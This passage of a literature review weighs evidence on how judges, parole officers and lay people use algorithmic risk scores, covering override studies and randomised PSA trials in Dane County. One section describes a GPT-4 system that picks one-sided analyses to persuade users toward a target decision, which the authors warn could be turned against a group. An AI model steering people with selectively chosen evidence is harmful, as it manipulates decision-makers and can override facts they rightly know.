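In *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges' Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants*, Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020) report one of the few experiments with real judges. They gave 340 judges a written description of a case and varied whether the defendant was relatively poor or affluent and whether the judge received a risk assessment. The assessment made judges less likely to imprison the affluent defendant and more likely to imprison the poor one, although it contained the same information for both.

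One explanation is that a risk assessment could shift a judge's attention from blame to risk. A judge thinking about blame may see poverty as a reason for leniency, while a judge thinking about risk may see it as a sign that the defendant is more likely to reoffend. The judges were deciding a hypothetical case, so we can't tell from this experiment how large the effect would be in court.

Some evidence from lay people fits this explanation. According to the abstract of *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, a NeurIPS talk on joint work with Green, seeing risk scores made participants more risk-averse in their decisions. If judges react the same way, a score could increase detention even without changing their estimates of risk.

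### What people take "high risk" to mean

Many courts give judges a label such as "high risk", with or without a percentage. The same label can stand for very different probabilities, such as the 55% arrest rate at the PSA's top score for a new arrest and the 11% rate in its top violence group. A judge who reads "high risk of violence" may imagine a probability much closer to 55%.

Someone also has to choose the probability at which each label begins. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi ask whether a 35% chance of reoffending should count as high, and whether the cutoff should be lower for violent crimes. They argue that this is a question of values, because lowering the cutoff causes more false alarms and raising it misses more people who reoffend. A judge who sees only the label accepts someone else's cutoff without knowing what it is. She also has no starting odds to combine with a likelihood ratio,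 so she can't work out how much a new fact should change her estimate.

Labels can also exaggerate small differences, because two people on either side of a cut-off may have almost the same risk but get different labels. Green and Chen cite an analysis of court records from Broward County in which judges penalised black defendants more harshly than white defendants for crossing into a higher risk category. Their own experiments don't show how people read labels, because participants saw percentages.

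### Why lay people seemed to match COMPAS

In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018), untrained people online read a short description of each defendant from Broward County and predicted whether he or she would reoffend within two years. Their pooled answers were right about 67% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS, a commercial tool. If untrained people could match the tool, judges would have less reason to start from its score, but Green and Chen point out that this tie depends on pooling many people's answers. COMPAS was more accurate than individuals working alone, and a bail hearing normally has one judge.

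Dressel and Farid also told participants after every answer whether it was correct. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think this feedback probably explains much of the participants' success. Feedback can raise people's accuracy even if they learn nothing about which defendants are more likely to reoffend. Suppose 30% of defendants reoffend, but a participant at first expects half to. After twenty cases she notices that most do not, so she says "no" more often, and her accuracy rises.

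The descriptions also made the task easier by listing the same few relevant facts for everyone, whereas a judge may have to find those facts among police reports, victims' statements and lawyers' arguments. Lay people's accuracy in the experiment is therefore a poor guide to unaided judgment in court. However, the material a judge sees might contain a useful fact, such as a hospital stay, that such a description would leave out.

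In *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated Dressel and Farid's experiment and got nearly the same result under similar conditions. But algorithms beat people on the three other datasets the researchers tried, by an especially large margin when participants got no immediate feedback. Algorithms also did better than people when the researchers supplied a longer list of risk factors. So giving people more facts does not guarantee that they will catch up with a model, at least if the model has those facts too.

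### Deciding before seeing the score

In their second experiment, Green and Chen tested possible remedies for these problems. Each participant assessed 40 defendants from a pool of 300 in one of six versions of the task.

| What participants saw | Reliably better than no score? |
|---|---|
| The profile only | comparison group |
| The profile and the score | yes |
| The score already filled in as their answer, which they could change | yes |
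| The profile first, then the score after they had answered, with a chance to revise | yes, and the best version |
| The score with a list of facts that raised or lowered it | yes |
| The score, then the real outcome after each answer | no |

People who answered before seeing the score also did best in a parallel experiment on loans. However, the average reward across all the pretrial versions was 0.768, compared with 0.803 for the score alone and 0.781 for always answering 30%.

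In every version, participants failed to adjust their reliance on the score to how well it performed, and they still used it differently for black and white defendants. Green and Chen had hoped that listing the facts behind a score would stop people from counting those facts twice. The list did not remove the racial bias, and they did not test separately whether it reduced double counting.

Deciding first helped Green and Chen's participants, who had no private information, mainly by making them read the profile before the score could influence them. In the sales experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues, forecasters had private information about some products and did better when they stopped averaging. This difference in information may explain why the results seem to conflict. A judge who knows about a hospital stay is more like the forecasters.

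### Forcing reflection and showing uncertainty

Having people decide before they see the advice is one of several techniques that researchers call cognitive forcing. Others make people wait for the advice or request it. The aim is to make people think about the case instead of just accepting the advice. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing and getting a second opinion among the methods that helped people follow good advice and reject bad advice.

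Only one cited study tested the effect of showing people how uncertain the AI was, and it reported no effect. A risk score already expresses uncertainty, since a 48% risk means the person is about as likely to stay out of trouble as not. A judge would learn something new if the report also showed how few similar people the estimate was based on, or how accurate such estimates had been in her county.

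Another approach is to withhold the score when it is unlikely to help. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022), participants predicted the risk of 50 defendants, and after each prediction an algorithm decided whether to show them the score. The study also included an ideal version, which showed the score only when it was closer to the true outcome than the participant's prediction. No court could use that version, because it requires knowing in advance what the defendant will do.

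### Adaptive analysis by a language model

In *From Text to Trust*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tried to improve people's use of a reoffending model by adding analyses from the language model GPT-4. The reoffending model gave a yes-or-no prediction and was right 62% of the time. For each fact about a defendant, GPT-4 wrote a short analysis of how that fact might have contributed to the prediction, such as that a felony charge made reoffending more likely. GPT-4 had no access to the model's workings, so its analyses were plausible justifications rather than true explanations.

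In the first stage, 150 people each assessed 15 defendants. Some saw only the model's prediction, some also saw all the analyses at once, and some saw them one at a time in random order. The analyses did not significantly change people's accuracy or how well they used the model.

The researchers then built a system to choose which analyses to show. It first estimates what a typical person would decide about the defendant without help, and combines that estimate with the model's prediction to get a target decision. It then uses data on how earlier participants reacted to pick the analysis it predicts will move the user closest to the target. The user reads the analysis and clicks to agree or disagree. The system repeats this until it predicts no further benefit.

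In a new experiment with 397 people on the reoffending task, those who used this system followed wrong predictions significantly less often than those who saw only the model's prediction. The system did not significantly reduce how often people rejected correct predictions. Its users were more accurate than people who saw all the analyses or a random selection, but Li and colleagues report no significant gain in accuracy over people who saw only the prediction. Users also saw fewer analyses, an average of 2.5 per defendant compared with 4.7 when the order was random.

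The system selects evidence to persuade the user toward a target decision. When the target matched the model's prediction, 69% of the analyses it showed supported that prediction, compared with 15% when the target differed. Li and colleagues warn that someone could use the same method to turn decisions against a particular group.

It would also be risky in a court where the judge knows facts that are missing from the database. The system uses only recorded facts to calculate its target and to predict what a typical person would conclude from them. In the car theft case, those facts would include the missed hearing but not the hospital stay. If the judge rightly wanted to lower the risk estimate, the system might show her reasons not to.

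### Fairness explanations in a parole task

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested a chart that warned people about possible racial bias in an AI's recommendations. The 48 participants, none of them experts, made parole decisions on their own, with a recommendation, and with both a recommendation and the chart. The researchers invented the recommendations and used random numbers to produce the charts. They balanced the recommendations so that neither the recommendations nor the charts helped participants tell who would reoffend.

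Accuracy was about 60% in every condition, but Daish and colleagues report that the chart made decisions fairer, because the gap in a participant's accuracy between black and white candidates, or between men and women, shrank. However, participants made only eight decisions alone, compared with 16 with a recommendation and 32 with the chart, and small samples tend to produce larger gaps by chance. The last row of the table shows the average gap we would expect from an unbiased person who is right 60% of the time.

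| Average gap in accuracy, percentage points | Alone, 8 decisions | Recommendation, 16 decisions | Recommendation and chart, 32 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between black and white candidates | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Between men and women | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Expected from luck alone | 27 | 19 | 14 |

Luck could therefore explain the whole improvement. Daish and colleagues concluded from a simulation beforehand that the different numbers of decisions would not matter, but this arithmetic suggests that they did. A fair test would give people the same number of decisions in each condition.

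The researchers also report that the share of parole denials that were correct rose from 45% to 63%. This is hard to reconcile with the unchanged accuracy. Half the candidates were reoffenders, so a group that is right 60% of the time must be right in more than half of all its denials. The 45% probably comes from averaging each participant's share of correct denials, when some participants denied parole to very few people. Participants also found the version with the chart harder to use.

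### When people and models do better together

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from many fields, published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people or the AI alone, whichever was better. This small shortfall of 0.23 standard deviations was concentrated in tasks where people had to make a decision. Results were more promising in tasks that involved creating something. Combinations tended to gain when people alone were better than the AI, and to lose when the AI was better.

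Green and Chen's experiments are too early to be among the 106, but they follow the same pattern. The score predicted better than the participants did, so seeing it improved their predictions, but those predictions were still worse than the score alone. Later reviews, including Raees and Papangelis's, have not overturned this pattern. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that advice has had only modest effects on lay predictions of reoffending.

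Most of these crime experiments can't show how much a person gains by adding a fact that the model lacks, a limitation that matters a great deal for Rudin's argument. Participants saw the facts that the model used and little else, apart from details such as race or a photograph. In Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's notation, they had X but almost no U. With nothing useful to add to a well-calibrated score, they could usually do no better than copy it. The experiments can still reveal double counting and other mistakes.

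Most participants were also not judges. Judges have training and experience, and their decisions have real consequences, but they may not use case files much more thoroughly. In a bail experiment by Dhami and Ayton (2001), described by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, a rule with only two factors best fit the decisions of about three-quarters of participants. A judge who habitually relies on two facts may overlook the hospital stay even when the lawyer mentions it. A judge who notices it knows more about that case than the model does, which may put her in the situation where Vaccaro and colleagues found gains. Only records of real decisions, including overrides of a score, can show how often that happens.

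## Studies of judges who override scores

A judge overrides a score when her decision departs from the score or its attached recommendation. Judging whether overrides are wise by counting how many people released against advice got into trouble would be misleading, because court records don't show what jailed people would have done if released or what the judge was trying to achieve.

A court learns how people behave on release only if a judge releases them. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this obstacle. Suppose a score favours release for 100 people and a judge jails 12 of them anyway. The records would look the same whether all 12 or none of them would have fled if released.

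Judges may also care about things other than risk, which economists call omitted payoffs. One judge might release a 19-year-old with a high score because she thinks the score overstates his risk. Another might accept the score but think jail would do a teenager too much harm. If he is arrested again, only the first judge predicted wrongly, but the two decisions look the same in a count of arrests. A third judge might agree with the score for every defendant but be willing to accept more risk.

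### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Many courts assign judges to cases by rota, so lenient and strict judges get similar defendants. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) uses this similarity to study bail in New York City.

Suppose two judges each get 1,000 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 135 miss court. The strict judge releases 700, of whom 98 miss court, or 14%. Researchers know whether each of the lenient judge's 900 missed court, so they can use an algorithm to pick out the 200 with the highest predicted risk and treat them as jailed. If 50 of those 200 missed court, the remaining 700 include 85 who did, or about 12%. This matches the strict judge's release rate with fewer people missing court, and researchers don't have to guess how jailed defendants would have behaved.

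In one simulation, Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that their algorithm could cut missed hearings by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% without more missed hearings. Judges had released nearly half of the riskiest 1% of defendants, and more than half of those released then missed court. If the judges had been using facts the algorithm didn't have to find the safe people in that group, the ones they released should have missed court much less often.

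The judges Kleinberg and colleagues studied never saw the algorithm's predictions, so the results are about unaided judgment rather than overrides. The researchers checked some of the other aims judges were most likely to have and found that the algorithm could also reduce violent crime and racial disparities, but a judge might have had aims that weren't checked.

In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2024) developed a test that allows much more for what judges know and want. Suppose 40% of the defendants a judge released from the riskiest tenth missed court. Suppose also that more lenient judges' records show that at most 25% of the people she jailed from the safest tenth would have missed court. She could have had fewer missed hearings, with the same number of people in jail, by jailing some of the first group and releasing some of the second. No private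 knowledge can justify her pattern, because the 25% limit already allows for the possibility that she jailed the highest-risk people in the safest tenth.

The test needs some limit on the judge's aims, since a judge who could care about anything could justify any decision. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, tried several limits. One allowed a judge to treat people differently by race and age, and another by race and whether the charge was a felony. They studied the 25 judges who heard the most cases between 2008 and 2013, about 243,000 in all, and found that at least 20% of them made systematic mistakes about who would miss court.

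These judges reacted too little to differences in predicted risk, treating high-risk and low-risk people as more alike than they were. The 20% is a minimum, because a judge fails the test only if no outside information could justify her decisions, so judges who make smaller errors can pass. However, a judge could fail without misjudging anyone's risk. For example, if she was reluctant to jail single parents, and single parents missed more hearings, her decisions would look like prediction errors.

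A judge who misuses recorded facts may still know something useful that the records lack. To test whether such knowledge improves on a score, researchers need a court where judges see the score and override it.

### Sixty-two judges and a points table

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 bail cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges received two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest, together with a recommendation, which they could override. The recommendation was to detain defendants who scored 6 for a new arrest and to release all others, sometimes with regular check-ins.

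The scores came from a points system based on age, criminal record, current charges, and whether the person was already on probation, parole or pretrial release. The report showed only the final scores, but every judge was trained in the system, had a full list of its factors, and could work out the detailed totals. The model was therefore much closer to the PSA than to a black box. It also predicted almost as well as a more complex machine learning model.

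Judges overrode the recommendation in 18% of cases. They jailed 12% of the people the system recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining. The high-risk people they released were 14.8 percentage points more likely to miss court or be arrested again than low-risk people released on the system's advice. But this doesn't show that the overrides were mistakes, because a judge who agreed with every score but wanted to release more people would produce the same pattern.

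Angelova and colleagues compared each judge's decisions with those based on the score alone at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared her decisions with releasing the 80% who had the lowest scores. A judge who differed from the score only in how many defendants she released would do as well as the score. A judge would do better than the score only if she was better at picking whom to release.

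The researchers still needed to know how the people with the lowest scores would have behaved if the court had released all of them. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score, so their results came close to the answer. To estimate the rest, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the share of released people who got into trouble, and extended the line to a release rate of 100%. Without random assignment and this extrapolation, the share of judges doing worse than the score could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on what one assumed about the jailed defendants.

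| Rule | Share of people released | Of those released, share who missed court or were arrested |
|---|---|---|
| Judges' actual decisions | 83% | 15.9% |
| Follow the system's recommendations | 84.5% | 13.8% |
| Release everyone | 100% | 14.7% |

At the judges' own release rates, discretion raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by an average of 2.4 percentage points. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the score and 10% did better. Their 2025 version in the *Review of Economic Studies* gives the same two figures.

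They also estimate that 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing people at random. This finding is less secure because its standard error is 14 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all of the judges. The figure of 90% has a standard error of 6 points and changed little when the researchers counted only missed hearings, only new arrests or only violent arrests. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases also tended to do well in the second half, so luck alone does not explain their results.

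Omitted payoffs are less of a problem here than in most courts because the law in this city allows bail judges to consider only the risk of missed hearings and new arrests. Some judges may still have had other aims, such as sparing young people jail. But when the researchers divided the defendants by race, age, education and severity of charge, they found that in every group at least 74% of judges did worse than the score.

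This is the closest evidence from a real court on whether judges can use case-specific knowledge to improve on a score. The judges saw a score and had access to facts it left out, the outcomes were real, and which judge heard each case was partly random. The results suggest that a minority of judges can use what they know to improve on the score, but that reading the factors behind it doesn't by itself stop most of the others from doing worse than the score. No comparison group saw a black-box score, so the judges might have done even worse without the list of factors.

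The judges also had unusually little extra information. They generally decided from the written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. The defendant appeared by video from jail, the prosecutor was almost never there, and the public defender offered only perfunctory information. In the car theft case, a lawyer's account of the hospital stay might have come too late to affect the decision. Judges who hear fuller arguments could have more to add to a score, but they would also have more chances to react to something irrelevant.

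### What the better and weaker judges did with outside facts

To find out what separated good overrides from bad ones, Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into two groups. The weaker group contained judges with at least a 90% chance of doing worse than the score, and the better group contained everyone else. The better group is therefore not the same as the 10% who beat the score, and may include judges who were more likely than not to do worse than it. As a group, the better judges' rate of missed hearings and arrests was still 1.5 points below the score's, while the weaker judges' was 3.5 points above it. Sorting judges by their results may exaggerate this difference, because some will have landed in their group by luck.

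The two groups overrode the score about equally often, at similar scores, and for people with similar records. Both were 13 to 15 percentage points less likely to release someone who was already on probation or parole than someone with the same score who was not. The score already counted probation and parole, so this looks like the double counting that Green and Chen found among lay people, although judges in this court had a list they could have used to avoid it.

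The researchers next trained one model per group to imitate its decisions, using only the facts behind the score. The two models performed almost identically, and slightly worse than the score itself. The better judges outperformed the model trained on their decisions, which suggests that they were using something outside the recorded facts. The weaker judges did worse than their model, so whatever they were adding made their decisions worse on balance.

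The written report contained several facts that the score left out. The table shows those that the two groups treated differently.

| Fact in the report but not in the score | Weaker judges, compared with better judges | Did it help to predict trouble? |
|---|---|---|
| No telephone number | released these people less often | not much |
| Out-of-state address | released these people less often | not much |
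| A violent charge involving an adult | released these people more often | yes |
| A warning from the pretrial officer, such as a threat to a victim | released these people more often | yes |

The weaker judges gave too little weight to facts about violence and threats, and too much to a missing telephone number, which may seem important because the court can't call to remind the person about a hearing. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the better ones said they put less weight on demographic facts, particularly race, and more on mental health, drug use and money. The survey is only suggestive, because few judges answered and they were describing their own habits.

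The facts in the table explain only a small part of the difference between the groups. When the researchers added the report's outside facts to their imitations of the judges, the expected rate of missed hearings and arrests changed by about 0.1 points for the better group and 0.3 for the weaker one. Most of what made the better judges better is still unknown, so it is hard to teach to others.

Part of the better judges' advantage may come from the conditions they set rather than from better prediction. They were 9 percentage points more likely than the weaker judges to require drug or alcohol treatment or testing, 7 points more likely to forbid contact with a victim, and 13 points more likely to order supervision. The weaker judges were 10 points more likely to set cash bail. If treatment and supervision prevent some arrests, a judge could beat the score without predicting any better. Her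 knowledge of the case would still be useful, but for choosing the right condition rather than for correcting a risk estimate.

The study also shows how judges react to unrelated events. After a judge heard the case of a person accused of committing a killing or another very serious violent crime while on pretrial release, the judge's release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.4 percentage points over the next four shifts, then returned to normal. The fall was 10 points for non-white defendants and less than one point for white defendants, and it came almost entirely from the weaker judges. In Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's notation, these judges were adding noise to their decisions, which mostly harmed defendants with low scores.

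Judges' backgrounds would not help a court much in identifying the better ones. The better judges had no more experience than the others and didn't differ noticeably in gender, race, political party or legal training. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but the researchers tested many characteristics, so this result could easily be due to chance.

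### The current charge

Rudin gives the seriousness of the current crime as an example of a fact that judges should add. The findings from the mid-Atlantic city partly support her choice. The score there used some information about the charge, but the report described the charge in more detail, and whether it involved violence against an adult helped to predict trouble. The weaker judges gave this detail too little weight.

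The evidence from New York is less encouraging. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein discussed the work of Kleinberg and colleagues in *Algorithms, Correcting Biases* (2019). He concluded that the algorithm beat the judges largely because the judges put too much emphasis on the current offence, which he called "current offense bias". They tended to treat defendants with a low flight risk as dangerous to release if the charge was serious, and those with a high flight risk as safe to release if the charge was minor.

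These findings are compatible. New York's judges were supposed to predict missed hearings, and a serious charge may be less useful for predicting those than for predicting a new arrest. The severity of a charge is also distinct from whether it involved violence against an adult, so judges could overuse one and underuse the other.

The New York result suggests a risk in Rudin's example for courts using COMPAS or the PSA. A judge who learns that the score leaves out the seriousness of the crime has a good reason to take it into account. But judges already tend to give seriousness too much weight, and she can't learn from a points table how much it deserves.

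### Kentucky and Virginia

The studies described so far compare judges with a score or algorithm during a single period. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson, an economist and law professor, tracked bail in Kentucky after a 2011 law required judges to consider a risk assessment. She found that the law changed how judges set bail but only slightly increased releases, and that this increase faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed hearings and pretrial crime also rose slightly. Once she allowed for different trends in different parts of the state, she found no effect on racial disparities in detention.

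Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found a similar decline in Virginia, where judges received risk scores when sentencing people for felonies. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), they report that the scores at first led judges to give longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. But they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

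When the Virginia judges departed from the risk scores, young defendants benefited most. Youth adds heavily to the score because young people reoffend more, but judges systematically gave them shorter sentences than the score implied. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider the young less to blame. Stevenson and Doleac therefore warn that earlier research may have overstated how badly judges predict. A researcher who looked only at reoffending would count each lenient sentence as an error, even if the judge knew the risk.

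A readable score could help a judge apply her own views about sentencing, which has little to do with prediction. If she thinks that youth should not lengthen a sentence, she needs to see the points for age so that she can subtract them from the total.

Other research from Kentucky suggests that some overrides have more to do with avoiding blame than with risk or justice. Between 2011 and 2013, judges received recommendations along with the risk predictions in some cases but not in others. Albright found in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that a recommendation of leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that the recommendations changed decisions even when the predictions stayed the same. Albright suggests that a recommendation makes a mistake less damaging for the judge, who can point to official advice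 if a released person commits a crime.

Elections also affect how often judges follow advice. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) reports that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain just before the vote, and went back to normal soon afterwards. The rate of missed hearings and new arrests changed little. Defendants' scores and judges' access to private facts had no obvious reason to change around an election, so we can't take a high override rate as a sign that judges know a lot about their cases.

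Judges' overrides also differ by the defendant's race. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Albright found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override the lenient default for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar moderate risk scores. A study by the Data Collaborative for Justice, a research group, found that New York City judges were more likely to ignore a recommendation of release if the defendant was Black, according to Hell Gate's *NYC Judges Have a Tool to Help Them Rule on Pretrial Detention*. These gaps don't by themselves prove bias, since the judges may have had other information, but it is hard to see why that information would so often count against Black defendants.

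### Overrides by probation and parole officers

Probation and parole officers use risk scores to decide how closely to supervise people, and many of their tools include a formal override. An officer first calculates the score, then may move the person to a higher or lower risk level and record the reason. Most of these people live in the community, so researchers can observe whether they reoffend and whether the original or the adjusted level predicted it better.

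Suppose 10% of people at the low level and 40% at the high level are arrested again, and officers move 100 people from low to high. If 35 of the 100 are arrested again, the officers have noticed something the score missed. If only 12 are, the original level was nearly right, and the overrides have made the high level a less reliable guide to who will reoffend.

Such comparisons have mostly had discouraging results. Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo (2012) studied overrides of a widely used tool in Ontario and found that officers mainly raised people's risk levels, especially those of sex offenders, and that this made predictions less accurate. Guay and Parent (2018) also found a loss of accuracy in Quebec. Their title, *Broken Legs, Clinical Overrides, and Recidivism Risk*, refers to Meehl's example of a fact that justifies abandoning a formula. In *Risk Assessment Overrides*, Cohen, Lowenkamp and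 colleagues (2020) reported that overrides also reduced accuracy in federal supervision in the United States.

Selective labels matter less here than in bail research, but the override can still affect the outcome. A person at a higher level gets closer supervision, which might prevent a crime and make a correct override look mistaken. It might also uncover offences that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, making a mistaken override look correct. Omitted payoffs matter too, because an officer who raises a sex offender's level may be thinking about how terrible a new offence would be rather than how likely it is. That could be a sensible reason for closer supervision, but it will make the levels worse at predicting who reoffends.

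### Whether to limit overrides

People who want to limit overrides argue that discretion does measurable harm to defendants and victims. Angelova and colleagues estimate that automating release decisions, at the judges' existing release rates, would prevent about 300 missed hearings and new offences a year in the city they studied. They think most decision-makers may do better to follow the recommendation strictly. Rambachan and Ludwig estimate that a statistical rule would do at least as well as the New York judges who make systematic mistakes, across a range of views about how to weigh missed hearings against detention. They present this as a thought exercise and expect judges to keep the final decision.

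Defenders of overrides argue that a strict rule against them would also bind the people who use discretion well. Angelova and colleagues accept this, and conclude that no single policy on human oversight will be right everywhere, because its effect depends on the skill of the people it governs. Stevenson and Doleac's findings support a different defence, that if the law directs judges to consider blame as well as risk, a sentence that departs from a risk score may be what the law requires.

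Another argument for overrides is that scores are sometimes wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had made the system display some wrong risk scores. The staff didn't know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. Evidently, the other information they had about each family helped them notice a problem. A rule against overrides would have forced them to act on the faulty scores. This is some of the best evidence that people can catch a bad score, though it comes from a child welfare hotline and not a court.

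The two sides disagree more about what a court can do with judges who differ from the average than about the average judge. Angelova and colleagues say that their estimates are generally too imprecise to rate individual judges reliably, which is a problem for the obvious compromise of letting only good judges override. An override rate of 18% in their data works out at roughly 110 overrides per judge over more than three years, and the court never learns what would have happened in many of those cases, so a judge could lose her discretion because of bad luck.

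They propose training instead. Courts could tell judges to disregard race, to consider what a defendant can afford before setting cash bail, and to study the outside facts about released people who later got into trouble. They also suggest adding the useful facts to the score so that judges wouldn't have to weigh them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list when overrides help among the questions that research has hardly answered.

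Courts could make the question easier to answer by recording the reason for every override, as many probation agencies already do. Researchers could then evaluate each reason for overriding, rather than each judge. The mid-Atlantic city's 62 judges made about 6,800 overrides, and if a tenth of those cited a missing telephone number, researchers would have nearly 700 cases to test whether that was a good reason. However, a rule that allowed overrides only for proven reasons would exclude facts too rare to test, such as the hospital stay.

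## Randomised trials of a published score in Wisconsin and Utah

In Dane County, Wisconsin, and in four Utah counties, researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge received a PSA report. Cases with and without the report were otherwise alike on average, so any consistent difference between the decisions must come from the report. Studies of overrides, by contrast, have to infer what judges would have done without a score. The PSA suits a test of Rudin's argument because its points tables are public and the report lists the value of every input. Imai and colleagues, who first analysed the Dane County data, believe this was the first randomised trial of an algorithmic risk score in real court decisions. Experiments in Manhattan and Philadelphia decades earlier had tested guidelines for setting bail.

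### Even and odd case numbers in Dane County

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, a court employee in Dane County numbered cases in the order they arrived. Staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave the report to the judge only if the case number was even. Prosecutors couldn't steer a case into one group, because only the employee knew which number would come next.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, compared the judge with the PSA using interim data on 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial. They present the results as an illustration of their method, not as the trial's final findings. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) published the final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*.

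According to the interim analysis, the same judge made the decisions in both groups. This rules out differences between judges as an explanation for any difference between the groups, but the comparison can't distinguish people who use a score well from those who use it badly.

The judge's decision differed from the PSA's recommendation in 30.1% of cases without the report and 24.5% with it. The difference of 5.6 percentage points has a standard error of 2.0, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

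| Share of people given a signature bond | Judge without the PSA | Judge with the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| PSA recommended a signature bond | 85.1% | 88.6% |
| PSA recommended cash bail | 56.7% | 48.4% |
| All cases | 74.8% | 74.4% |

Seeing the report seems to have made the judge a little more lenient with people who had favourable PSA scores and stricter with the rest, and the two changes cancelled out. Even when she had the report, she gave signature bonds to nearly half the people for whom it recommended cash bail.

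Imai and colleagues found hints that the report made decisions more lenient for women at every level of risk and stricter for men with high scores. They found no substantial effect on racial differences. The shift toward leniency was concentrated among non-white women, of whom 17 of 81 got cash bail without the report and 6 of 73 with it. The share among white women stayed at about 21%. With so few cases and several subgroups examined, this could easily be chance.

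### Counting errors that no one can observe

A judge can make two kinds of error. A false negative is giving a signature bond to someone who then misses court or is arrested. A false positive is requiring cash bail from someone who, if given a signature bond, would have come to court and not been arrested. The misclassification rate is the share of all cases with either error. The records show the false negatives but not the false positives, because of the selective labels problem.

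Random assignment avoids this problem. Chance forms the two groups, so each should contain about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Suppose that share is 700 in every 1,000. If the judge gives signature bonds to 520 of the 700 without the report and 530 of the 700 with it, she must have required cash bail from the other 180 in the first group and 170 in the second. The report has therefore prevented ten false positives per 1,000 cases. Any total other than 700 would give the same difference, so the researchers don't need to know it.

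Applying this to the counts that Imai and colleagues published for the three outcomes gives the following changes.

| Effect of showing the PSA, per 1,000 cases | False negatives | False positives | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed hearing | +2 | +6 | +8 |
| New arrest | −11 | −7 | −17 |
| New violent arrest | +8 | +12 | +20 |

None of these changes is distinguishable from zero. The margin of error on the last column is roughly 70 per 1,000 for the first two outcomes and 50 for violent arrests. Ben-Michael and colleagues used slightly updated data, adjusted for recorded facts about each person, and also found no significant effect on any outcome. The first row is the least reliable, because missed hearings occurred in 18% of cases in the updated data but 29% in the earlier counts.

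They conclude that the PSA did not improve the judge's decisions. The data are consistent with that conclusion, but also with a modest benefit or a modest harm. If the PSA had prevented 30 errors in every 1,000 cases, which a court might well consider worthwhile, a trial of this size would probably not have detected the effect.

The method assumes that the report affects defendants only through the judge's decision. That would be false if, for example, she told a defendant that his score was high and this made him more careful to attend court. The method also assumes that a report in one case doesn't affect her decision in the next. She saw the PSA in about half her cases and might gradually have learned which facts it counts, as people pricing flats learned the value of a bathroom. If she then used those facts in the other half too, the trial would understate the PSA's effect on her decisions.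 Imai and colleagues report evidence that earlier cases didn't affect later ones, though gradual learning would be harder to detect.

### The judge against the recommendation alone

The PSA's recommendation is on record for every case in Dane County, so researchers can ask what would have happened if the court had always followed it, even though the PSA never decided a case by itself.

In the 943 Dane County cases without a report, the judge's decision differed from the PSA's recommendation in 284. In 195 of these, she gave a signature bond when the PSA recommended cash bail, so the records show how the person behaved on a signature bond. In the other 89, she required cash bail when the PSA recommended a signature bond, so the records don't show how the person would have behaved on one.

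Suppose the people in the 195 cases were arrested again at the same rate as everyone else she released, about 30%. Then about 60 were arrested and 135 were not. Following the PSA would have avoided 60 false negatives and added 135 false positives. The 89 remaining cases could change the result in either direction:

- If all 89 would have been arrested on a signature bond, the PSA would have made 89 more false negatives, for a total of 164 more errors than the judge.
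- If none would have been arrested, the PSA would have avoided 89 of her false positives, for a total of 14 fewer errors.

So the comparison of all errors is inconclusive, but the PSA makes at least 46 more false positives either way. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate such limits properly, and narrow them by also using the cases with a report.

Their results follow the same pattern. The PSA alone produced substantially more false positives than the judge, particularly for non-white people, while the difference in false negatives was generally not significant. Its overall error rate was significantly higher than the judge's for violent arrests. The paper's introduction reports the same for missed hearings, but its detailed results don't support this. In those results, the judge is clearly better on missed hearings only if a false positive is at least 1.63 times as bad as a false negative,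 whereas the overall error rate treats the two as equally bad.

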